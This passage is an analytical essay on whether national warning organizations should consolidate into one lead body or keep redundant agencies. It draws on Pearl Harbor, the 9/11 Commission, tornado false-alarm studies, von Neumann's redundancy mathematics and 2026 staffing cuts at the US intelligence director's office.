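# Centralization versus redundancy in warning organizations

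## What a warning organization does and how it can be arranged

A warning organization's job is to notice a coming danger, judge it and tell those who can act. The danger may be an invasion, a terrorist attack or an epidemic. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study of how warnings succeed and fail, gives several examples. From 1978 to 2011, the United States had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, whose task was to warn explicitly of developments of major concern. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's assessments staff warns of threats to the country's interests. NATO has an Intelligence Warning System meant to anticipate crises well in advance.

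A government with several agencies must decide how to divide this job. It can name a lead body, one organization with final responsibility for judging and issuing warnings on a danger. It can go further and consolidate, moving work from several bodies into one or under one head. Or it can keep redundancy, with more than one body able to do the same job, so that one can succeed where another fails. Much of the push for a central body goes back to Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Signs of the attack were scattered through the US government and did not reach its leaders in time. Trujillo (2012), in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?*, calls this failure the catalyst for the modern American intelligence community.

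### From signal to action

A warning has to get through five steps. Someone collects information, someone judges what it means, and someone issues the warning, which includes getting it to people with the power to act. Those people then have to believe it and act on it.

Warning can fail in different ways at each step. When collectors gather a great deal of information that does not point to any single outcome, analysts tend to fall back on broad assumptions about how the world works. Even a sound judgment has to be communicated. "Warning that exists only in the mind of the analyst is useless," wrote Cynthia Grabo, whose books on warning analysis are classics. A warning passes through many offices on its way up, and a superior in any of them may hold it back. Defenses take time to mobilize, so past a certain point even an accurate warning that reaches the right people helps little. Officials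 at the top lean toward the status quo, and they know that the warning may be wrong and that acting on it will be expensive.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows that a warning's success can depend solely on whether its recipients believe it. American agencies warned in detail that an invasion could come, and the Biden administration accepted the warning. The French and German governments did not, in part because they remembered earlier American intelligence failures. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the Russians invaded and had a difficult journey out by land. Ikani counts the American case as a success even though the invasion went ahead. On this view, a warning fully succeeds when decision-makers receive it in time, take it seriously, understand what it is about and know that it is up to them to act.

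*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, cites research by Borer, Twining and Burkett on the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They argue that American intelligence gave an unambiguous warning in all three cases, but that presidents and defense leaders largely failed to recognize it as one because they were pursuing other policies.

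### One body or several, step by step

Because the steps are separate, a government can decide for each one whether to have one body or several, whether collectors, teams of analysts or official voices. The European Union has many collectors and one center of analysis, the Single Intelligence Analysis Capacity. The center combines civilian and military analysis, but it has no power to collect and depends on what the member states send it. A government could also have one satellite agency pass the same pictures to several teams of analysts who work apart. For years the United States had a single warning officer and, at the same time, an official doctrine at the CIA that every analyst is a warning officer, according to a paper Davis (2003) wrote for the agency's Sherman Kent Center.

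The last steps can also be centralized or divided among several bodies. A warning may go to one president, or to a dozen ministries and cities that can each take precautions without waiting for the others.

In *Designing Regulation Across Organizations*, the legal scholars Camacho and Glicksman (2021) develop this way of thinking for government in general. They separate three things that reformers often confuse: how centralized authority is, how much the authority of different bodies overlaps, and how closely those bodies coordinate. Each can vary by task. After the Ebola outbreak, for example, the Obama administration created a directorate that centralized national authority over biological emergencies, partly to gain economies of scale in producing and distributing information. It left much of the planning with separate agencies because each knew a different part of the problem.

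Coordination is the easiest to overlook. Putting offices inside one large organization does not ensure that they share what they know, and separate bodies can share everything without merging. *Differentiating Centralization and Coordination in National Intelligence after 9/11* (2019) argues that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress mistakenly centralized parts of American intelligence to fix what was mainly a lack of coordination.

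When several people or bodies judge the same danger, a decision rule, such as "any one suffices" or "two of three", must turn their judgments into one warning. The outcome also depends on how they divide the work. Zegart (2011), in *Implementing Change*, retells an example from the political scientists Bendor and Hammond. An agency has nine analysts, each watching one type of terrorist group in one region. Each analyst reports a 1 if he or she thinks those groups are stepping up their activity, and a 0 otherwise.

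| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Al-Qaeda affiliates | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Iran affiliates | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unaffiliated groups | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three bureau chiefs each supervise three analysts. A chief alerts the director if at least two of the three analysts report a 1, and the director alerts the president if at least two of the three chiefs raise an alert. Suppose the bureaus are organized by region. Region A has three 1s, but B and C have only one each, so only one chief alerts the director and the president gets no warning. If the bureaus are instead organized by type of group, with the same reports and the same rule, the al-Qaeda and Iran bureaus have two 1s each, so two chiefs alert the director, who alerts the president.

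Pooling the bureaus' files can reverse the conclusion each bureau reached separately, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose one bureau's files show that 10 of 50 al-Qaeda affiliates are planning attacks and none of 10 Iran affiliates are. Another bureau's files show that all 10 al-Qaeda affiliates are planning attacks, and 40 of 50 Iran affiliates are. Both bureaus report, correctly on their own figures, that al-Qaeda's affiliates are more likely to attack. A director who pools the files finds 20 of 60 for al-Qaeda and 40 of 60 for Iran, and concludes the opposite. Which answer is more useful depends on whether the director cares about all the groups together or only the groups one bureau covers. But a director who receives only the bureaus' conclusions, and not the evidence, will see that they agree and have no reason to look further.

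### Misses and false alarms

A warning organization can make two kinds of error. It can fail to warn of a real danger (a miss) or warn when there is no danger (a false alarm).

A hypothetical case shows why it is hard to reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. A warning organization has watched a hundred border crises, ten of which ended in an attack. In each crisis, its analysts counted how many of four warning signs were present, such as troops moving up to the border or diplomats sending their families home.

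| Signs present | Crises that ended in attack | Crises that ended quietly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

If the organization warns only when it sees all four signs, it raises 2 false alarms but misses 6 of the 10 attacks. If it warns at three signs, it misses 3 attacks and raises 10 false alarms. At two signs it misses only 1 attack but raises 30 false alarms, and about three in four of its warnings are wrong. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the organization needs better evidence or better judgment, so that it can tell real preparations from bluff more reliably than these four signs allow.

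A decision rule among several bodies works much like the line in this example. If any one body can trigger the warning, misses become rarer and false alarms more common. Requiring all of them to agree has the opposite effect.

A false alarm does little harm compared with a catastrophe, which favors a very low threshold for warning, but false alarms also make officials less likely to act on later warnings. Davis observes that officials remember warnings that came to nothing and worry about the cost of defensive measures that may prove unnecessary, so they delay acting on the next warning or reject it. The political scientist Richard Betts made a related point in 1978. In Trujillo's summary, a government that treats every threat as serious becomes less sensitive to the real ones. An organization that warns too readily can therefore produce another kind of miss, in which it warns of a real threat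 and officials ignore it.

False alarms are also hard to count after the fact. A government that heeds a warning may deter the attack, leaving no attack to show that the warning was right. Ikani quotes McCarthy's line that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms." Such a warning is not a false alarm by the definition above, because the danger was real, but an outsider often can't tell. This can distort comparisons between the records of two warning organizations.

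### Strategic and tactical warning

Warnings also differ in what they are about. Strategic warning tells leaders that a danger is growing. Tactical warning tells them that it will strike here, and soon. In the definitions Davis gives, tactical warning is a search for the details of a particular incident: who will attack, what, when and by what means. Strategic warning concerns changes in the level or character of a threat, well before there are signs of any specific attack, and its purpose is to help officials decide how well prepared to be. (Older American texts can mislead here. As the CIA's *Strategic Warning* notes, US thinking long treated warning as a judgment that an attack was imminent.)

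Davis compares a government to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come. Good lighting will put some burglars off, strong locks will stop others, and if one gets in, an alarm will make him grab something and run. The homeowner can take these measures without knowing the date, but has to pay for them even though a burglary may never happen.

The September 11 attacks were a tactical surprise, but Davis is much more hesitant to call them a strategic one. According to the public record, intelligence agencies had warned clearly and often that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was likely and becoming more so, and many responsible officials believed them. The government still did not take protective measures equal to the threat. Of the five steps, those through belief succeeded, but action failed.

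The two kinds of warning need different things, so they may suit different structures. Tactical warning often depends on fitting small details together quickly, which seems to favor putting them all in one place. Strategic warning rests more on inference from broad evidence. Competent analysts can disagree about it for a long time, and a second opinion may be worth more than a faster answer. This is only a presumption, but it suggests that a government could reasonably centralize tactical warning and have several offices do strategic warning. Those offices would also have to defend their resources. When American intelligence shrank in the 1990s, the cuts seemed to Davis to fall much harder on strategic than on tactical warning, and after September 2001 its leaders moved still more analysts to tactical work.

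### Duplication and overlap

Redundancy comes in two forms. Duplication means that two or more bodies do the same entire task, as when two analysis centers each use all the available evidence to assess whether a neighbor is about to invade. Overlap means that bodies with different main tasks do some of the same work. For example, a health ministry and an army medical service both track disease outbreaks, one to protect the public and the other to protect soldiers, and either might notice a new one first.

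The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, draws a similar distinction. It uses "duplication" for agencies that carry out the same activities or provide the same services to the same people, and "overlap" for agencies with similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. GAO generally treats both as something to reduce or manage, but its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) accepts that a large or complex effort may need several agencies. The report criticizes overlap that nobody manages. For instance, thirteen federal agencies work against consumer scams without a national strategy, and they do not work together to collect data on how common scams are.

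Camacho and Glicksman point out that two agencies overlap only if they share both a subject and a function. An agency that intercepts messages about a danger and another that analyzes them work on the same subject, but neither can do the other's job, so if either fails, the warning fails. A government can therefore have a dozen agencies concerned with one danger and no redundancy at any step.

### Three positions

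Supporters of consolidation argue that when reports are scattered among many organizations, no one sees the pattern or is accountable for missing it. They would give one lead organization access to all the evidence and make it responsible for the warning.

Supporters of redundancy point out that every organization sometimes fails, however good its people are. They want several organizations to watch for the same threats, so that one may catch what another misses and leaders can see where the experts disagree.

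Betts took a third position in 1978, arguing that some failures will happen under any structure because the causes are mainly political and psychological, and the worst mistakes are most often made by the leaders who receive the intelligence. In his view, reorganizing can make failure somewhat rarer, but each remedy tends to create a new weakness, and a government has to be ready to live with some unforeseen disasters.

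## The case for consolidation: one body that sees everything and answers for it

Advocates of consolidation begin with attacks that a government as a whole knew enough to expect, although nobody inside it did.

### Scattered signals

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter supplied the vocabulary for this argument in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). A signal is a clue that points to an adversary's action or the intention behind it, in a definition reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). Noise is the background of irrelevant or misleading clues that obscures the signal.

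American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables in 1941. In a cable of September 24, Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. The Army translated it on October 9, but nobody forwarded it to the commanders in Hawaii. The cable did not stand out on its own, because Japanese consuls were reporting on ships in other ports too. To see more in it, someone had to compare it with the other intercepts, the naval radio traffic and the embassy reports, and that was nobody's job. Even the few senior officials who saw the intercepts usually read them one at a time while a courier waited to take them back. Stanford University Press's summary of its book *Pearl Harbor* describes pieces of information lost in noise, slowed by bureaucracy or withheld under security rules, so that "at the center of the decision no one had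 completed the puzzle."

Scattering clues among separate bodies quickly reduces the chance that any one of them will recognize an attack. If an analyst needs three clues, and each lands at random with one of four bodies that do not share, the chance that all three land with the same body is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 16. With *n* bodies and *k* clues it is (1/*n*)^(*k*−1), which for a single body is always 1. Real clues don't land at random (the office that watches Japan gets most of the clues about Japan), so the true odds are better. The odds fall when the clues are of different kinds, such as a visa record, an intercepted call and a flight school's complaint.

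The clues to the September 11 attacks were mixed in this way. The 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks and reported in 2004, traced who had held which clues. Two future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, had attended an al-Qaeda meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000.

| Clue | Who had it | Since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mihdhar had a visa for the United States | CIA | January 2000 |
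| Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | CIA | March 2000 |
| A leading figure in the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole had been at the same meeting | CIA | January 2001 |
| Suspicious numbers of extremists might be training at Arizona flight schools | FBI, Phoenix | July 2001 |
| Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspected extremist with little flying experience, wanted to learn to fly a large jet | FBI, Minneapolis | August 2001 |

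The CIA put the two men on a watchlist only in late August 2001, after an FBI analyst on loan to the agency worked out that they might be in the United States. The FBI then gave the search for Mihdhar to an agent who had never handled that kind of lead, with thirty days to finish it.

In each case the Commission examined, "no one was firmly in charge of managing the case" and able to draw intelligence from anywhere in the government. The Commission thought the usual labels, a failure to share information or to connect the dots, described "the symptoms, not the disease." Its chapter *How to do it?* distinguished cooperation, in which one agency defines the problem and asks others for help, from joint action, in which agencies define the problem together from the start and may define it differently than one would alone.

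That distinction matters because the obvious objection to consolidation is that bodies can share their files without merging. If the four bodies in the example above shared everything, the chance that someone held all three clues would also be 1. Consolidation's defenders reply that people share what they think is worth sharing, and they may not recognize a clue's value until they see it with another clue. The CIA officers who knew about the visa had no particular reason to think of Arizona flight schools, and the agent in Phoenix could not ask about men he had never heard of.

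I think this reply counts seriously against sharing on request, but much less against a common database that every analyst can search.

The FBI's own record also complicates the argument, because it had both the Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui case under one head and nobody there connected them before the attacks. FBI headquarters did not even tell its acting director about Moussaoui, although the CIA's director had heard about him in August. A lead body therefore needs both common ownership of the files and someone assigned to look for connections across them.

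Wohlstetter did not expect a better structure to remove the difficulty of recognizing a signal. She thought a lot of information could make a signal harder to hear, especially for people listening for the wrong one. The economist Thomas Schelling, in the foreword that SKMurphy quotes, blamed "a poverty of expectations", meaning an obsession with a few familiar dangers. A central body collects the noise along with the signals, and if its analysts expect an attack on the Philippines, they may dismiss the evidence about Hawaii as routine espionage.

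### When everyone is responsible

Schelling's list of what goes into a surprise includes "responsibility so poorly defined or so ambiguously delegated that action gets lost," and dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. This happened in Hawaii in 1941, where the Navy was responsible for long-range air patrols and the Army for protecting the fleet in harbor. After Washington sent both a warning in late November, the Army's commander wrongly assumed that the Navy was flying the patrols, and the Navy's commander wrongly assumed that the Army was on full alert with its radar running around the clock. The congressional committee that investigated the attack on Pearl Harbor recommended unity of command at all outposts like Hawaii.

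Sixty years later, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had the first names of Mihdhar and Hazmi from calls it analyzed in late 1999. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the NSA saw its job as supporting other agencies and waited for one to ask who the men were, but none did. A search of its own database would have suggested Hazmi's full name. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team.

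Psychologists call this tendency diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. The students then heard what seemed to be another participant having a seizure, but was actually a recording. Some believed that they alone could hear it, while others believed that one or four other people were also listening. The last column below, calculated from the study's figures, gives the chance that at least one person in a group of each size would report the seizure before it ended, if everyone behaved like the students tested and decided independently.

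| People who could hear | Share of students who reported it in time | Chance that at least one would |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

On these figures, five potential helpers are as likely to produce help as one, because each listener did less as the number grew. If warning offices behave the same way, a government that pays for five gets no more reliability than it would from one. That is far from certain, because an intelligence agency has a legal mandate and a paid night shift, and its staff may well expect blame if they stay silent. The experiment is most relevant to dangers that fall between mandates, where no office is clearly responsible for giving the warning.

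Consolidation also makes clear who is responsible for a missed warning. If five bodies might have warned and none did, each can blame the other four. A lead body knows beforehand that it will be blamed for a miss, which gives it a reason to chase a missing file or wake a minister. But blame can also discourage warnings, as with Schelling's watchman, who fears a scolding for getting his superior out of bed. An office that faces heavy penalties for a miss and light ones for a false alarm will warn too often, and if the penalties are reversed it will keep quiet.

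### Scarce experts and secrets

Few people know a given danger well, and spreading them across agencies can leave every office short of experts. Ten specialists in one building can argue with each other, cover nights and holidays, and divide up the subject. If the same ten are split into pairs across five agencies, they can do little of this, and all five pairs will read the same cables. Several agencies were running their own terrorism centers by 2004, and the 9/11 Commission found too few experienced experts to staff them all. It also noted that each center sent its own requests to the overstretched NSA.

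The number of offices kept growing. In *A Hidden World, Growing Beyond Control* (2010), Dana Priest and William Arkin of the *Washington Post* counted 1,271 government organizations working on counterterrorism, homeland security and intelligence. Analysts in these fields published about 50,000 intelligence reports a year, so many that officials routinely ignored many of them. Congress had already created a central intelligence office by then, so putting one office over the agencies does not by itself stop them from multiplying.

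In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, a 2011 law review article, Doran argues that overlap in American government mostly wasn't chosen to improve reliability. He attributes it to congressional committees, which have overlapping jurisdictions and each gain by creating and protecting their own programs, so that redundancy arises "by accident rather than by design." An accidental backup may still work, but supporters of consolidation can fairly ask for evidence that a particular overlap catches what another agency misses, and need not assume that it exists for that purpose.

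Officials restrict access to intelligence from the most revealing sources because those sources are often the easiest to lose. Schelling compared such intelligence to a string of pearls "too precious to wear." Each additional body with access increases the risk of a leak. If each has a 2 percent chance of leaking a source in a given year, independently of the others, the risk is 2 percent with one body and about 18 percent with ten. Officials therefore tend to give each office only part of the secret, which leaves no office able to judge the whole. Consolidation lets them keep the number of readers small while someone still sees everything. It also means that a single spy or careless employee can expose everything, a drawback that its advocates tend to mention less.

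### One official voice

The last argument is that the public may disregard warnings that come from several agencies. People who hear one agency order an evacuation and another advise staying put may follow neither instruction. If every agency can sound its own alarm, the false alarms also add up, and Schelling's list includes the alarm "that has gone off so often it has been disconnected."

Weather services have taken consolidation furthest. The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather, promotes the principle of a single official voice, under which only the national weather service issues public warnings of dangerous weather. In the United States, that is the National Weather Service, which has more than a hundred local forecast offices. Each office issues tornado warnings for its own counties, so two offices do not normally warn the same town about the same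 storm. Television stations and private firms pass these warnings on and add their own forecasts.

Only the issuing of warnings is consolidated here. Forecasters compare computer models from several countries and take reports from radars, aircraft and volunteer storm spotters. Britain went slightly further after the floods of 2007 and consolidated some of its forecasting. The Met Office forecast the rain and the Environment Agency forecast the rivers, and an official review recommended a joint center, which the two agencies opened in 2009.

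There is field evidence that false alarms lead to deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared places by false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed, using a regression to control for other influences on casualties. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, depending on how they measured the ratio. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period had cut deaths by 4 to 11 percent. The harm from extra false alarms was about as large as the benefit from earlier warning, so they saw no easy gain from issuing warnings more readily.

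A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), reached a different conclusion from a survey of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the real ratio in their county. The real ratio also did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths but could not observe what people did when the sirens went off, and counties with many false alarms may differ in ways the regression missed. Lim and colleagues asked people directly, but survey answers can differ from what people do.

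Even if Simmons and Sutter are right, their result supports only part of the argument. All the false alarms they studied came from a single service, so their result would show that people stop listening to an unreliable warner, but not that they would stop sooner with several. They would stop sooner if each warner could trigger a public alarm alone and the warners did not agree on a threshold. A single service can also confuse people. When Hurricane Sandy approached New Jersey in 2012, the National Hurricane Center expected it to lose its tropical structure before landfall. Under the rules of the time, the center left the warnings there to local offices, which issued them under other names. The Weather Service changed the rules the next year.

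### Critics of the 2004 reform

The 9/11 Commission recommended a national counterterrorism center and a National Intelligence Director to unify the agencies. It also recommended a government-wide information-sharing network, which would coordinate agencies rather than consolidate them. Congress created the center and a Director of National Intelligence in December 2004.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, attacked the plan in a 2004 review, *The 9/11 Report: A Dissent*, and in the book *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005). He argued that the Commission's recommendations did not follow from its own history. That history described particular lapses, such as late watchlisting and excessive caution about passing intelligence to criminal investigators, which the government could fix without a new chief. In his view the reformers were reorganizing against the last attack, with the benefit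 of hindsight and under the pressure of an election year. A director above some fifteen agencies would add a layer between analysts and the president, and would tend to flatten the differences in outlook that make rival agencies useful. (Posner and the economist Luis Garicano later put the case for such rivalry into a formal model.)

The Commission had anticipated the point about hindsight, and quoted Wohlstetter's remark that a signal is always clear after the event and obscure before it. Its defenders answer that so many lapses in a single case call for a common explanation, and that the lack of anyone in charge is a good one. They can cite a December 1998 memo by George Tenet, who nominally led all the agencies as Director of Central Intelligence. It declared that they were at war with al-Qaeda and should spare no resources, but the Commission found that it had little effect.

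But that episode can also support the critics, since the United States already had a nominal head. Dujmovic (2007), in a review of Richard Betts's *Enemies of Intelligence*, reports that Betts considered the new director basically the same figure as the old one. Presidents could have given the old director more authority but had not wanted to. A supporter of consolidation may reply that Congress never really tried it, because it gave the director responsibility without control of the agencies. That may be true, but the same argument would excuse any failure short of a complete merger, so it needs some independent evidence that more authority would have helped.

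Betts also objected to fusion centers, which bring analysts from several agencies together to work on one subject. A presidential commission had called for more of them in 2005, after intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons. He warned that they reduce competitive analysis, in which separate teams judge the same question so that their disagreements show. They can also grow into large bureaucracies that are hard to remove, and become new "stovepipes", channels that pass information upward but not sideways. A center for terrorism and another for weapons may fail to share information with each other, just as the CIA and FBI did.

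The best reply is that rivals can compete in judging a danger only if each has the evidence. In 2001 the CIA and FBI were not working from the same file on Mihdhar, so they were not giving the president competing readings of it. Pooling the evidence would not have reduced competition there, and would have made some possible. This argument supports collecting the evidence in one place, but it does not justify putting all the judgment there too, and Betts's warning still applies to that step.

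### A center that one appointee can weaken

Consolidation also makes a warning system depend on whoever runs the center. For example, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies. When its director, Tulsi Gabbard, stepped down in June 2026, President Trump made Bill Pulte acting director. Pulte headed the federal housing finance agency and had no national security experience. Banco (2026), in *US intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director*, reported that managers were telling staff to expect extensive cuts, after Trump said he wanted the office to shrink.

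The first round of staff cuts was small. A source said that those affected had no tasks or outdated ones (CBS News, *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, 2026). Within days, the office had placed a senior official on leave (DiMolfetta, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*, 2026). By July 10, Pulte was announcing a third round, aimed at "redundant, or non-critical, personnel" (The Straits Times, *US acting spy chief announces new round of staff reductions*, 2026). On July 28, he announced a fifth and put the total at about 30 percent of the staff within weeks, but did not say how many people that was (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026).

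Democrats had objected to an unconfirmed acting official making such cuts, according to Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026). That evening the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as the permanent director, 51 to 47. Clayton wanted to return the office to its "traditional" functions, including coordination among the agencies, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Palmer's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (2026). By November he was asking some of the departed staff to come back. The effort focused on people who had been on loan from other agencies, according to an NBC report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

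Pulte's defenders could say that he removed waste, and public reporting does not show whether the cuts caused any warning to fail. The cuts do show that one person can change a central office in under two months without a Senate vote. Supporters of consolidation would propose safeguards, such as a fixed term for the head, a minimum staff set in law and limits on what an acting director may do. They could add that the cuts were at least easy to see. Senators and reporters followed each round, but they could hardly have followed small reductions spread over 18 agencies.

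The damage was also easier to repair because the United States has only partly consolidated its agencies. Many of the people who left went back to agencies that still employed them, and Clayton knew where to find them. If Congress had merged the 18 agencies into one, these people would have had no home agency to return to.

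## The case for redundancy: several unreliable bodies can make a reliable system

Supporters of redundancy want governments to plan the kind of backup that Clayton had by luck. They ask how to arrange several fallible bodies so that the government as a whole fails much less often than any one of them.

### Landau's airliner

The political scientist Martin Landau opened *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with an account of an emergency landing. The plane's rudder had malfunctioned, but the pilot had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that "a commercial airliner is a very redundant system," and that this made it reliable.

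Orthodox public administration, by contrast, treated duplication and overlap as waste. Its ideal organization had exactly one unit for each job, each fitted to the next. Such an organization works only if every unit works. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), an essay on weapons buying that quotes Landau at length, gives the example of a 100-step process that succeeds only about 37 percent of the time, even though each step is 99 percent reliable. Warning has just five steps from collection to action, but if each works 90 percent of the time, the whole process succeeds only 59 percent of the time.

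Suppose the government now pays for two bodies at every step. It could run them as two separate chains that share nothing. A warning would then be lost only if both chains broke, so it would get through 83 percent of the time. Alternatively, each body could pass its results to both bodies at the next step. A step would then fail only if both of its bodies failed, which happens 1 time in 100, and a warning would get through 95 percent of the time. Both arrangements use the same ten bodies, but the second is more reliable because the bodies share results across agency lines.

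In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau also argued that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" cannot detect its own errors. If only one office works on a question, nobody has a second answer to compare with the first.

*The Arrogance of Optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) gives an example from the Vietnam War. The *New York Times* reported that Buddhists had taken over the radio station in Hue. Secretary of State Dean Rusk called the American consul there, who denied it, and at a party that evening Rusk denounced the paper to one of its journalists, Tom Wicker. Some weeks later the consul admitted to Wicker that the report had been true. He had denied it because he could tell from the way Rusk asked that Rusk did not want it to be true. A government with no source except the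 consul would have had no reason to doubt him. Rusk had a second source in the *Times*, but he believed the consul. Redundancy had produced the correct report, but it was of no use because Rusk had no sensible way to handle the disagreement between his sources.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Landau took his central idea from the mathematician John von Neumann. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a set of lectures at the California Institute of Technology, von Neumann asked whether an engineer could use parts that each err fairly often to build a machine that almost never errs.

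His first method was to build three copies of the machine and go with the majority. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3η²(1−η), or if all three are, which has probability η³. These add up to 3η² − 2η³, so if each copy is wrong 20 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4 percent of the time.

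Unfortunately, the part that counts the votes can also fail. If it reverses the result with probability ε, the chance of a wrong output becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Von Neumann pointed out that no machine of this kind can be more reliable than the last part its output passes through. If ε is 1/6 or more, repeating the vote over more stages does not help, and the output approaches pure chance. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1958) described this as a "Who will watch the watchman" problem.

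In a warning system, the vote counter is the coordinator who combines the reports and briefs the president. If three bodies are each wrong 20 percent of the time and the coordinator makes no mistakes, the majority result that reaches the president is wrong 10.4 percent of the time. If the coordinator gets the result backward once in twenty times, that rises to 14.4 percent. If the coordinator errs about 12 percent of the time, the three bodies do no better than one that reports to the president directly. The coordinator also matters when a single warning is enough to sound the alarm. If the coordinator loses a twentieth of all warnings, the rate of misses stays above 5 percent, however many bodies the government adds.

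In his second method, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires and each part with a large number of parts, so that the system no longer relied on a single last part. He counted a bundle as a "yes" only if nearly all its wires carried a signal. With parts that err once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3 percent of the time, while a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions two or three times in ten billion. Landau had this steep improvement in mind when he wrote that arithmetic increases in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability.

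Von Neumann estimated that the machines he cared about needed roughly 20,000-fold redundancy, which he called impractical for the technology of his day. His standard was extreme, though. One example was a computer that had to complete some 14 trillion operations without a mistake, whereas a government needs correct answers to a few questions a year. The advice to keep the channels separate for as long as possible still applies to governments, because if a warning goes straight to everyone who can act on it, no single office at the end can lose it.

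All of this assumes that the parts fail independently. Von Neumann himself thought this unrealistic, and the political scientist Scott Sagan, in a passage quoted by Farnam Street, warns that parts designed to be independent may not be so in practice.

### One body or three

The same reasoning applies to warning bodies. Let *p* be the chance that a body misses a real danger, and *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm in a quiet period. Suppose *n* bodies work independently and the government issues a warning whenever any one of them does. The government then misses a danger only if every body misses it, which has probability *p*ⁿ. In a quiet period, each body stays silent with probability 1 − *f* and all of them do with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

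In a 1973 article that Doran quotes, Landau gave the example of a system that fails 1 time in 100. Two such systems fail together 1 time in 10,000, three 1 time in a million and four 1 time in a hundred million. Those figures cover only one kind of failure, while the table below covers both missed dangers and false alarms. It assumes less reliable bodies, which each miss 20 percent of dangers (*p* = 0.2) and raise a false alarm in 5 percent of quiet periods (*f* = 0.05).

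| Bodies, any one of which can trigger a warning | Dangers missed | Quiet periods with a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 22.6% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 million | 40.1% |

Each extra body cuts misses to a fifth of what they were. False alarms rise by almost 5 percentage points with each of the first few bodies, and a little more slowly after that. Adding a second body is therefore much more worthwhile than adding a tenth, which prevents practically no misses but still adds 3 percentage points to the false alarm rate.

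Instead of acting on any single warning, the government could require warnings from two of the three bodies. It would then miss a danger if at least two bodies miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4 percent. The same calculation with each body's false-alarm rate of 0.05 gives false alarms in 0.7 percent of quiet periods. If all three bodies must warn, false alarms almost disappear, but the government misses nearly half of all dangers.

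How much an official should trust an alarm also depends on how rare the danger is. If the danger is present in 1 period out of 100, then 10,000 periods include 100 dangerous ones and 9,900 quiet ones. Over those periods, a single body gives 80 correct warnings and 495 false alarms, so only 14 percent of its 575 alarms are right.

| Rule | Dangers missed, of 100 | False alarms, in 9,900 quiet periods | Chance that an alarm is right |
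| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One body alone | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| Any one of three | 0.8 | 1,412 | 7% |
| Two of three | 10.4 | 72 | 56% |
| All three | 48.8 | 1 | 98% |

If a warning from any one body is enough to raise the alarm, about fourteen in every fifteen alarms are false. The tornado studies have reached different conclusions about whether the public stops listening when false alarms are common, but a cabinet could plausibly do so.

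"Two of three" produces about half as many misses and a seventh as many false alarms as a single body. A single body can't achieve that by changing how readily it warns. In the earlier example of border crises, moving the threshold always reduced one kind of error and increased the other. "Two of three" can reduce both because three independent judgments contain more information than one. The usual objection that more warners must mean more false alarms is therefore right about "any one suffices" but wrong in general.

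### Which rule to use

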